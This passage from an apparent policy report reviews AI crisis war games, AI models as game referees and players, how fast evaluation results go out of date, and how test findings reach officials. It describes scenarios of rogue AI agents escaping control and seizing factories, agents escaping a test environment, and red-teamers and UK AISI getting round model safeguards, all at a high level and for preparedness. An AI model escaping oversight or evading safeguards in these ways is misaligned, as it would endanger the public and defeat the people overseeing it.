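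Some of these requests follow closely from the story. The designers made the government a backer of the dangerous model, and the players then discussed how hard it is to act against a national champion. The designers also left the players without an independent assessment, and the players asked for one. UK AISI, whose work includes such assessments, helped develop the exercises. This doesn't make the requests wrong, but a government that has not funded an AI developer should give the national-champion problem less weight. The request for thresholds is more informative, because officials would struggle to decide what counts as a crisis in almost any version of the story.

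### RAND's "Day After AGI" series

RAND has run far more exercises of this kind in the United States. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 or 14 players a run. He described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations.

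In the rogue-agent scenario that Smith and colleagues describe, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and power and water systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents beyond anyone's control, which have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories.

Players in all four sessions argued about who was responsible, because the best responses to the two possibilities conflicted. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but needed its help to lock down networks if the agents were acting alone. They therefore asked for a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks, and for a private channel to Beijing that both sides would set up before a crisis. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's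 defences and isolating possibly compromised data centres. In the two sessions that discussed public messaging, players disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

Uncertainty about the attacker had a different effect in the Cyber Surprise scenario, which RAND ran six times for a report. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article about that report, players learned that a Chinese AI system was rapidly repairing the software flaws that the United States used to spy on Chinese networks. Attacks on American companies and Taiwan followed, and the evidence suggested but did not prove that Beijing was responsible. Many players still favoured aggressive action, such as sabotaging the Chinese system, and some argued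 that the United States had to use its remaining access before losing it.

Players' existing beliefs could influence their recommendations as much as the events of the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which China started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claimed to have built it already. Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or slowing China's. Those who worried most about the safety of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Both groups had heard the same briefings, so the balance of opinion in the room could easily decide an after-action report's main recommendation.

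*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) summarises ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. Uplift trials can help with the first dispute, which the participants could not settle through discussion.

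RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about domestic unrest between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. They faced a Chinese campaign that exploited American anger about AI and job losses, then turned to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. They thought the campaign's messages were unconvincing in themselves but succeeded because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. They also noted that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without a clear way to contact federal agencies.

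A larger RAND report on loss of control draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The games used five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and a crisis for business and civil society. The business and civil society scenario also appears in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers another set of 26 games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from part of the same period. Some games may appear in more than one report, so adding the totals could double-count them. In the economic games, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment schemes could respond, and that tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose.

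Several requests recur across the series and the three European exercises:

| Request | Crises in which it came up |
| --- | --- |
| A government's own ability to evaluate AI | State-backed model, race to AGI, rogue agents, economic disruption |
| Faster identification of attackers | Rogue agents, Chinese cyber system, domestic unrest |
| Response plans ready before the crisis | Rogue agents, Chinese cyber system, biological crisis, domestic unrest, economic disruption |
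| Working relationships with AI developers | State-backed model, race to AGI, rogue agents, domestic unrest, economic disruption |
| Quicker cooperation with other governments | State-backed model, rogue agents, Chinese cyber system, domestic unrest |

The agreement on response plans is the least surprising, because the organisers set out to learn which plans players thought someone should write. The request for independent evaluation is more informative for a ministry. Players made it in scenarios about crime, a foreign rival, a runaway system and mass unemployment, and each time they had to make decisions based on a company's claims or incomplete intelligence. Staff who can test a model would therefore be valuable to a ministry whichever of these crises is coming.

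### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game about competition to build advanced AI. Teams play governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu. It started in 2018 as free role play, and its designers gave it a fixed structure in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

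The teams usually fell into a race. Companies assured governments that they took safety seriously, but often gave it low priority in private. Teams frequently stole one another's models or technical secrets. They tended to form national blocs, and several often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so no single winner emerged. A losing bloc often used military action to stop the other from deploying its system. Government policy mostly reacted to events, and companies rarely cooperated unless a government stepped in. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they often deceived one another.

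The designers built competition into the game, so we learn little from the fact that players competed. We learn more from what players did after signing agreements, because the designers left them free to keep their word. But the findings come from the memories of three senior facilitators, whom an independent interviewer questioned after the games. People remember dramatic games better than dull ones, and a facilitator who has watched 20 races may interpret the next game as a race too. Counts from notes taken during each game would better support claims that something happened "often".

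The facilitators also came away more worried about a direct military conflict over AI, and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. This shows that running a game can change the facilitators' opinions, but not that their new opinions are more accurate. They also learned a practical lesson about assigning roles: even American players found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

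### Exercises inside AI companies

AI companies hold exercises of their own. In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI incident. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which summarised the report, they were mainly considering a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water. The causes they imagined included a swarm of agents escaping from a company's test environment and a criminal finding a new way to misuse an existing model. OpenAI said it uses such exercises to prepare for various circumstances and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Several people in the industry told Axios they expected a major incident within six to 12 months, but unnamed insiders' expectations are weak evidence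 about timing.

Much of this planning concerns the public and political reaction. The companies want to influence the laws that American politicians might consider after a disaster, and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that some scenarios focus on how to educate Congress. This preparation is normal for a company, but it differs from what the health ministry needs. A company could be ready for a congressional hearing and still have nobody on duty who can close an account on a Sunday. Unless the companies publish after-action reports, outsiders can't tell which kind of response they have practised.

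Joint exercises avoid part of this problem. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that participants worked on how government and industry could share information. CISA did not disclose the incident they simulated. It used the session to help develop a written guide to cooperating during AI incidents, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. A ministry could ask the developer of a new model to join a similar session before release, while the company still has a reason to agree.

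### AI models as referees and players

Each human session needs a dozen or more people, so organisers have good reason to try AI models in some roles. Epstein tested them as adjudicators, using 378 actions from nine games about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. A player states an action's chance of success, the adjudicator turns this into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the adjudicator.

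He compared four ways of judging actions: a rulebook, an AI model that could adjust the rulebook's number, an AI model that set the number freely, and a panel of four AI judges. The amount of freedom a model had mattered more than whether the model was Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the same model judged the same actions a second time, it changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes if it started from the rulebook and 14 to 16 per cent if it judged freely. Replacing Claude with Gemini changed only about 3 percentage points more of the outcomes than having the same model judge again, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

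The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. A reader who saw only the totals would think the panel and the rulebook agreed on almost every outcome. One of the exercise's published findings depended on just 15 rulings. If each ruling independently has a 15 per cent chance of changing when the exercise is repeated, the chance that at least one changes is about 91 per cent. If each has a 5 per cent chance, it is still about 54 per cent.

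The experiment has clear limits. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Epstein tested software from an organisation he belongs to, and the players followed a script. He measured how consistent the rulings were, not whether they were right. He had no human adjudicators for comparison, and they might have changed their minds just as often. But the precautions the experiment suggests are easy to take. A ministry that uses an AI adjudicator should start it from a rulebook, run each game more than once, and say how many rulings each conclusion rests on.

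AI models do worse as substitutes for the players. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led nuclear powers against one another in 21 crisis games. Over 329 turns, the models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though both options were available. Setting a deadline also changed the results dramatically. Against the other two models, Claude won all six games without a deadline but only two of the six with one.

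Payne, whose own models did not play against people, summarises a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. They also failed to reflect meaningful differences between the opponents they faced. Newer models may behave differently, but before using them to replace officials, the ministry would have to show that they reason like its officials, and it would need those officials for the comparison. It could still use AI players to rehearse a scenario and find contradictions in the story before the real session.

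### What an exercise is evidence of

An exercise provides evidence of how its particular players reasoned about a particular scenario. Downes-Martin thinks the players' reasoning matters more than their decisions, and the rogue-agent sessions show why. A government facing a different attack would learn little from a tally of votes for and against confronting China, but it could use the finding that the choice depended on who was responsible.

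Players' statements also differ in how strong they are as evidence. An official who says her agency has no list of exposed hospitals is reporting something she knows, and a colleague can check it. But she is making a prediction when she says an early warning system would have contained a pandemic, because the exercise never tested that. RAND plans to repeat the rogue-agent scenario with some of the capabilities that players requested. This may show whether players would use them well, but the designers will still decide how well the capabilities work.

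Designers influence exercises in other ways too. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control over AI because people often describe that risk as very large. They withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, which made players likely to ask for better ways to identify attackers. They also made small changes to the scenario between sessions to sharpen the discussion, so the four runs were not exact repeats. Organisers can test their own influence by deliberately changing one feature. For example, the European officials might have cared less about their relationship with the national champion if they had encountered the open-weight model first.

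The choice of players can also bias the results. RAND first looked for people whose office dealt with AI policy, then added people from agencies that AGI might affect, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people recommended by its own experts or other invitees. This is a sensible way to find informed players, but it is less likely to include officials who think the subject is overblown. Senior officials who play Cabinet members are also imperfect substitutes for them, since they don't have to face voters.

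Funding raises a similar concern. The funders of the rogue-agent exercises included Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom support work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. Even if that is true, funders affect which crises researchers study. RAND funded the domestic unrest games itself, and their players asked for some of the same things as players in the rogue-agent exercises, which is mildly reassuring.

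The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. An after-action report can't show that officials needed an exercise to reach its conclusions, because they might have reached the same ones by reading the scenario at their desks. The number of participants can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Players in one room influence one another, so the three European exercises are closer to three observations than to 50. If officials raise an issue in all three sessions, and the sessions are a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of such sessions in which officials would raise it starts at about 29 per cent. Ten sessions out of ten would lift that lower limit to about 69 per cent, but the estimate would still apply only to similar officials and scenarios.

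A ministry can close part of this gap with little extra work. It could randomly assign half of the invited officials to read the scenario alone and write down what they would do and what they would need. The other half would take part in the exercise and then do the same. Someone who doesn't know which group wrote which answers would then compare them. If that person finds the same gaps in both sets, the ministry can save officials' time by circulating the scenario instead of holding an exercise. If only the exercise participants discovered that nobody could order the account closed, the exercise was worth holding, whether or not they later act on what they learned.

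## Keeping findings current while models change

Findings about AI models rarely last as long as findings about legal powers. If an exercise shows that no official can order a company to close an account, that finding holds until somebody changes the law or the contract. But a ministry may receive a careful report on a model that the company has already replaced, and then has to decide how much of the report still applies.

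### Four ways a sound finding goes out of date

Findings most obviously go out of date when a new model is released. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR may skip some releases entirely. Its list of recent models with no measurement has included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A model can also change while keeping the same name. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, where an earlier version had got stuck.

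Developers also have better models than the ones they sell. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's scores on its own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so tests of public models would not have covered them.

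Better elicitation can raise an old model's score. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of cyber tasks that limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When the testers removed the limit, the same model also solved the sixth on every attempt. An attacker willing to pay for more computing would get the better performance.

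A test can also become too easy to show improvement, because models that already score close to 100 per cent can barely score higher. Finally, a developer may change a model's safeguards after the test, as OpenAI did after UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. The change could make the product safer than the report suggests, or less safe if the company loosens a filter because customers complain.

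Once testers have shown that a model can do something dangerous, that finding holds for as long as people can use the model. A finding that models can't do something is more fragile, because a newer model or a better way of using the old one can overturn it.

### The arithmetic of delay

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during a delay of *L* months. The table uses the recent doubling-time estimate of about four months for METR's software tasks and two of UK AISI's estimates for cyber tasks.

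| Time since the tested model was current | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 8 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 2.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 14 times | 4.8 times |

GAO tested four chatbots in spring 2026 and reported in November, roughly six to eight months later. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete doubles every four months, they could by then complete tasks 2.8 to 4 times as long. The biology trial was published in 2026, but its novices used models from mid-2025. For an official reading it in December 2026, the evidence is about 18 months old, and on the same trend the leading models can complete tasks about 23 times as long. Counting from the publication date would greatly understate that gap.

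These factors are more useful for deciding whether to retest than for estimating how results have changed. A factor of 23 is too large for the trial's null result to count as a finding about current models. But the factors don't show that chatbots became four times as easy to misuse between GAO's test and its report, or that novices would now do 23 times as well in a laboratory. GAO tested whether safeguards held, and the companies may have strengthened them since. The novices struggled partly because the models gave them wrong advice, and a trend in software tasks is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of that advice.

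### Why longer tasks don't measure danger

Even on the kind of task that METR measures, a model's success rate on a given task grows by a smaller factor than its time horizon. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person four times as long as a model's 50 per cent time horizon. On the curve fitted to GPT-5's results, the model would succeed about 29 per cent of the time. If its horizon then grew by a factor of 2.8, its success rate would rise to about 44 per cent, about one and a half times the earlier rate.

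The same proportional increase in task length can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

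The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) notes that one Claude model's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes. Laboratory work, like making coffee, depends on perception and physical skill, so trends on software tasks are a poor guide to how much a model helps a novice in the lab.

Performance on real work can also lag far behind test scores. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published on internal tasks. AI succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for unclear or impossible requests. Estimates based on test scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Naam acknowledges that an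 expert in the field might be up to ten times faster.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. The rate varied widely between kinds of task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. These are the company's estimates of its own work, and none concerns attacks on hospitals.

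Danger also depends on how many people attempt an attack, what else they need and how well defenders respond. In the ministry's earlier calculation, doubling the share of groups with know-how raised the number of successful attacks by 6 to 100 per cent. But harm can also rise faster than task length, because a model that fails only at the last step of an attack may need only a small improvement to complete it.

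### Tests that models outgrow

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, doubling the maximum length a test can measure keeps it useful for only another four months. Models also solved Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, sooner than its builders expected.

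UK AISI's estimates of how fast cyber capabilities are growing have also changed quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut this to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies that task length grows 2.8-fold in a year, and the second almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and UK AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

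The 4.7-month estimate is based on few models, but it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them is left out. The long tasks are a more serious weakness, because only six take eight hours or more and UK AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Even if those six were a random sample of such tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it could solve would extend down to about 54 per cent.

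Other researchers have also found doubling times of a few months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. UK AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's software results.

The speed of AI progress seems better established than the level AI has reached. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long its tasks take people. Doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a plausible systematic error in those figures could make every time horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to nearly five months of progress if horizons double every four months.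 METR (2026) suggested that correcting for noisy task lengths might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60 per cent. Even a trend that survives a reanalysis of old data can change when new models arrive, as UK AISI's did.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation for METR's staff to score, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). These tasks are closer to real research, but a computer can't mark them automatically. Matt Putz, one of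 the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### How much time open-weight models leave

Restricting a closed model does much less good once criminals can download an equivalent, as they can in the scenario used in the European exercises. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. For cyber tasks, UK AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

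Neither estimate gives the ministry a reliable deadline. On a particular skill, open models may have already caught up, or may be much further behind than the average lag suggests. UK AISI's range comes from two models on cyber tasks, so it doesn't apply to biology. Both lags could lengthen if the developers of open models stopped publishing their best work.

The estimates are still useful for planning. If a closed model comes out on 1 January and equivalent open models follow four to seven months later, they arrive between May and August. A test that takes three months from release to report leaves the ministry one to four months to act. If the test takes six months, the ministry has at most one month, and the report could arrive two months after the open model. The ministry gains time if the developer shares the closed model for testing before release.

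Users can also train a downloaded model further. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard, but not necessarily a durable one against further training. Testers therefore need to try retraining an open model before reporting a reassuring result, and that result can still go out of date when somebody finds a better retraining method.

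### Remedies and their costs

An expiry date is the simplest remedy. If the best model can complete tasks of length *h*, and the ministry would become concerned at length *H*, the time left is approximately

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

With a doubling time of four months and a threefold margin, this gives about 6.3 months. But if the true value of *h* could be 2.3 times the measured one, the margin might be only 1.3, which gives about six weeks. The earlier date is safer to print on the report. A less precise test therefore needs repeating sooner, and few ministries can afford to repeat one every six weeks.

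The ministry has to decide in advance what happens if a finding expires before anyone has retested the model. A sensible rule would bar it from removing a safeguard on the basis of a reassuring finding that has expired, but keep a warning in force until somebody shows that the problem is gone. Developers may object that restrictions would then stay in place because testers have a backlog, so the rule also needs a deadline for testers.

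Some changes call for a retest before the expiry date, including a new model, a change to the safeguards, a better elicitation method, and an open-weight model that matches the one in the report. CSET recommends regular red-teaming, or building it into an organisation's ordinary testing, because a single exercise can't track change. Repeated testing quickly adds up to a lot of work and time. A METR time-horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, and several people review any that look like cheating. A laboratory trial with volunteers takes far longer than that to run.

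The ministry could therefore run a cheap set of tasks after every trigger, and repeat a human trial only if the scores change by a preset amount. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that saves computing by continuing a test where the estimates are uncertain and stopping it where they are precise. The cheap tasks must still be hard enough to register an improvement, because a model that already scores 99 per cent cannot improve enough to prompt a new trial.

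Testers can keep some tasks private, as Scale AI did with its chemistry questions, but outsiders then can't check whether the questions are good. Testers also need new tasks as models improve, but replacing all of them at once would make old and new scores impossible to compare. Keeping some old tasks alongside the new ones avoids this.

Rolling trackers combine several of these remedies. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports at the start of December 2026. The company tests new releases on private items, puts a measurement date on each chart and keeps a log of changes, with an entry on 2 December. It also gets new attacks from public competitions it runs, so its tests need not rely on attacks that developers have already blocked. A report dated 17 November gives a 1.4 per cent chance that a single attempt to get help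 with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra will succeed.

A ministry could use the tracker to notice that a new model's safeguards are weaker than its predecessor's, but should not treat it as a measure of risk. At a success rate of 1.4 per cent per attempt, 50 independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success. That rate also doesn't measure uplift. The tracker covers 54 models on the chemical benchmark but only 20 on the one for cheating by agents.

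Testers can also publish early and state what they don't know. UK AISI did this when it reported that two models had exceeded its trend, though it did not yet know what that meant. Early figures may need correcting, and readers may repeat them without mentioning the uncertainty. Outsiders may also be unable to check what is published. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

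Scenarios go out of date too, so each should name one early indicator that would overturn it and a person who checks for it. UK AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. This forecast was easy to check because it specified a clear outcome and a definite date, and it turned out to be wrong. Someone must confirm such a result before the ministry changes its plans.

On 12 October 2026, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the practices the institute considers most urgently needed and how it will help develop them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the publication as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. Testing during training matters for the ministry because it can reveal a new ability before anyone outside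 the company can use it.

In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, met in Seoul to continue work on international best practice. UK AISI's notes on the meeting also cover open questions in measurement. If countries test the same way, they can use each other's results instead of repeating the tests, which matters when a finding may be out of date within a few months. But a shared method takes time to negotiate, and the members may have to revise it as models improve.

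### Waiting for better evidence

The ministry can act on an early test or wait for a better one. Suppose a quick test suggests that a new model might double successful attacks on hospitals from 0.5 to 1.0 a year, and a proper trial would take six months. If the model does double attacks, waiting would allow 0.25 additional attacks on average, at a cost of £10 million if we use an invented figure of £40 million per attack. If emergency protection for those six months costs £3 million and would prevent all the additional attacks, it is worth buying when the ministry thinks the chance of a doubling is more than 30 per cent. If the protection would prevent only half of them, the chance has to exceed 60 per cent.

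The case for waiting is that early signs often mislead. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the core laboratory tasks with AI help. A ministry that kept paying for emergency measures because of such signs would waste money, and hospitals might stop taking its warnings seriously. The same calculation could justify almost any expense to guard against a very small chance of an epidemic, so officials also need evidence that the proposed measure would work.

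A six-month trial would give the ministry statistically stronger evidence about the model it tested, but that evidence would be less relevant to the decision because the leading models might by then be able to complete tasks 2.8 times as long. Waiting also uses up most or all of the time before an equivalent open-weight model appears.

It seems best to act on weak evidence when the measure is cheap and easy to reverse, and to start the stronger test at the same time. The ministry could pay for six months of emergency protection, with a fixed end date so that it has to review the trial's result before renewing. A permanent or very expensive measure should usually wait for that result. The strong test should also come before the release of a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies if a later test finds a problem.

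## Getting findings to policymakers

Even a sound, up-to-date finding may never reach the official who needs it. Findings about AI models reach officials by six main routes, which differ in who controls publication, how fast it is and what information is lost along the way.

| Route | Who controls publication | Speed | What often goes missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's system card | The developer | Usually the day of release | Evidence the developer considers confidential |
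| Government testing body | The body, or the politicians above it | Weeks to years | Attack methods, and sometimes the whole result |
| Legislative auditor | The auditor | Many months | Attack methods, and changes to the product since the test |
| International report | The expert writing team | About a year between editions | Details of particular models |
| Direct briefing | Usually nobody publishes it | Hours or days | A written record, and often the uncertainty |
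| Exercise with officials | The organiser | Immediate for players, months for others | Most of the players' reasoning |

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks. It comes out early because the developer has the results first, but the developer decides what to include. A company can also limit what outside testers publish, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

System cards sometimes include findings from government testers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI. This doesn't show whether CAISI found nothing or reported its findings to the companies privately.

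The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its results to inform policy and in its dealings with AI companies, national security partners and other governments, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). A British health ministry could therefore ask for more than the public version, and would be wise to do so. A press office can make a result sound more general than it is, as happened with the 40-fold rise in the time needed to break a model's safeguards. The public version may also be late, since the first trends report covered two years of testing.

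A legislative auditor such as GAO is more independent of ministers and companies, but GAO's report on four chatbots came out about six to eight months after the tests. International reports draw on many more sources but include less about any one model. They can also go out of date almost as soon as they appear, as the OECD's lowest trajectory did.

Briefings are fast and can include classified material. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new cross-party caucus in the US House of Representatives that plans to use them. After an AI incident, its members will use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to assess the causes and inform Congress's response. Those contacts may have an interest in the explanation they give, and outsiders can't check claims that were never written down. Officials who receive a briefing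 should ask for the written result behind it.

Officials who take part in an exercise can act on its findings before a report comes out. If they discover during the exercise that nobody can order an account closed, they can start working on that problem the next day. Everyone else depends on what the organiser publishes, which may be very little, as with CISA's 2024 exercise.

When deciding on a model's release, the health ministry would probably do best with a briefing from a government testing body, backed by a written result. It could then use slower, more independent reports to check whether the testing body had missed anything. This plan fails if somebody stops the testing body from reporting, which has happened at least twice in the United States.

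### A finished report that nobody published

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, attacking AI products that included Meta's Llama model, a video avatar generator and a security system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, says the testers found 139 new ways round the products' safeguards.

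The testers used a NIST framework to decide what counted as a failure, so the exercise tested the framework as well. They reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

The organisers finished a report, but NIST never published it. Several unnamed people told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One anonymous participant suspected that hostility to work on diversity was the reason. An unnamed former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

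The evidence that the report never came out is therefore much stronger than the evidence about why. If the main explanation is right, officials acted on a guess about what the next administration would want and didn't need an order from it.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of red-teaming and for NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. A completed example, including its list of categories that didn't work, could have helped the officials who had to carry out the plan.

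Representatives of the companies attended the exercise and could learn about the flaws in their own products, but their customers and other developers whose products might share those flaws didn't have that chance. The figure of 139 methods, about 1.7 per tester per day, is a poor substitute for the report. An official can't judge how weak the safeguards were without knowing how many attempts the testers made and how serious each success was.

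If published now, the full list would mostly describe products that have since changed. The criticism of the framework would still be useful as long as NIST keeps the vague categories, and it wouldn't help an attacker. NIST could have released that part separately. A sponsor can make this kind of loss less likely by agreeing on a publication date before testing starts and writing down who may delay the report and for what reasons.

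### The halt at CAISI

CAISI also belongs to NIST. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to a Reuters story published by ARY News, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

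In June, administration officials went further and told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

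The centre also lost two directors. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, reports that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's full version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, attributes this claim to two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

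Some parts of this account are much better supported than others:

| Claim | Who supports it |
| --- | --- |
| The Commerce Department removed its page about the testing agreements | Reuters, which checked the website |
| White House officials ordered the removal | Unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times |
| Officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments | Unnamed people, though Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped |
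| CAISI went on testing models privately | Unnamed people quoted by Hindustan Times and Transformer |
| The centre had no permanent head in November | The Associated Press, in its own words |
| Somebody asked staff to report informally to the White House | Two unnamed former officials |

Despite the halt, Scale AI published scores in October from DualChem, its joint project with the centre. But the centre had not resumed its own assessments by November, although the White House had declared a central part of the executive order complete in August. Officials may have had more of the order to carry out, but without an end date, people outside can't tell whether the halt is temporary or permanent.

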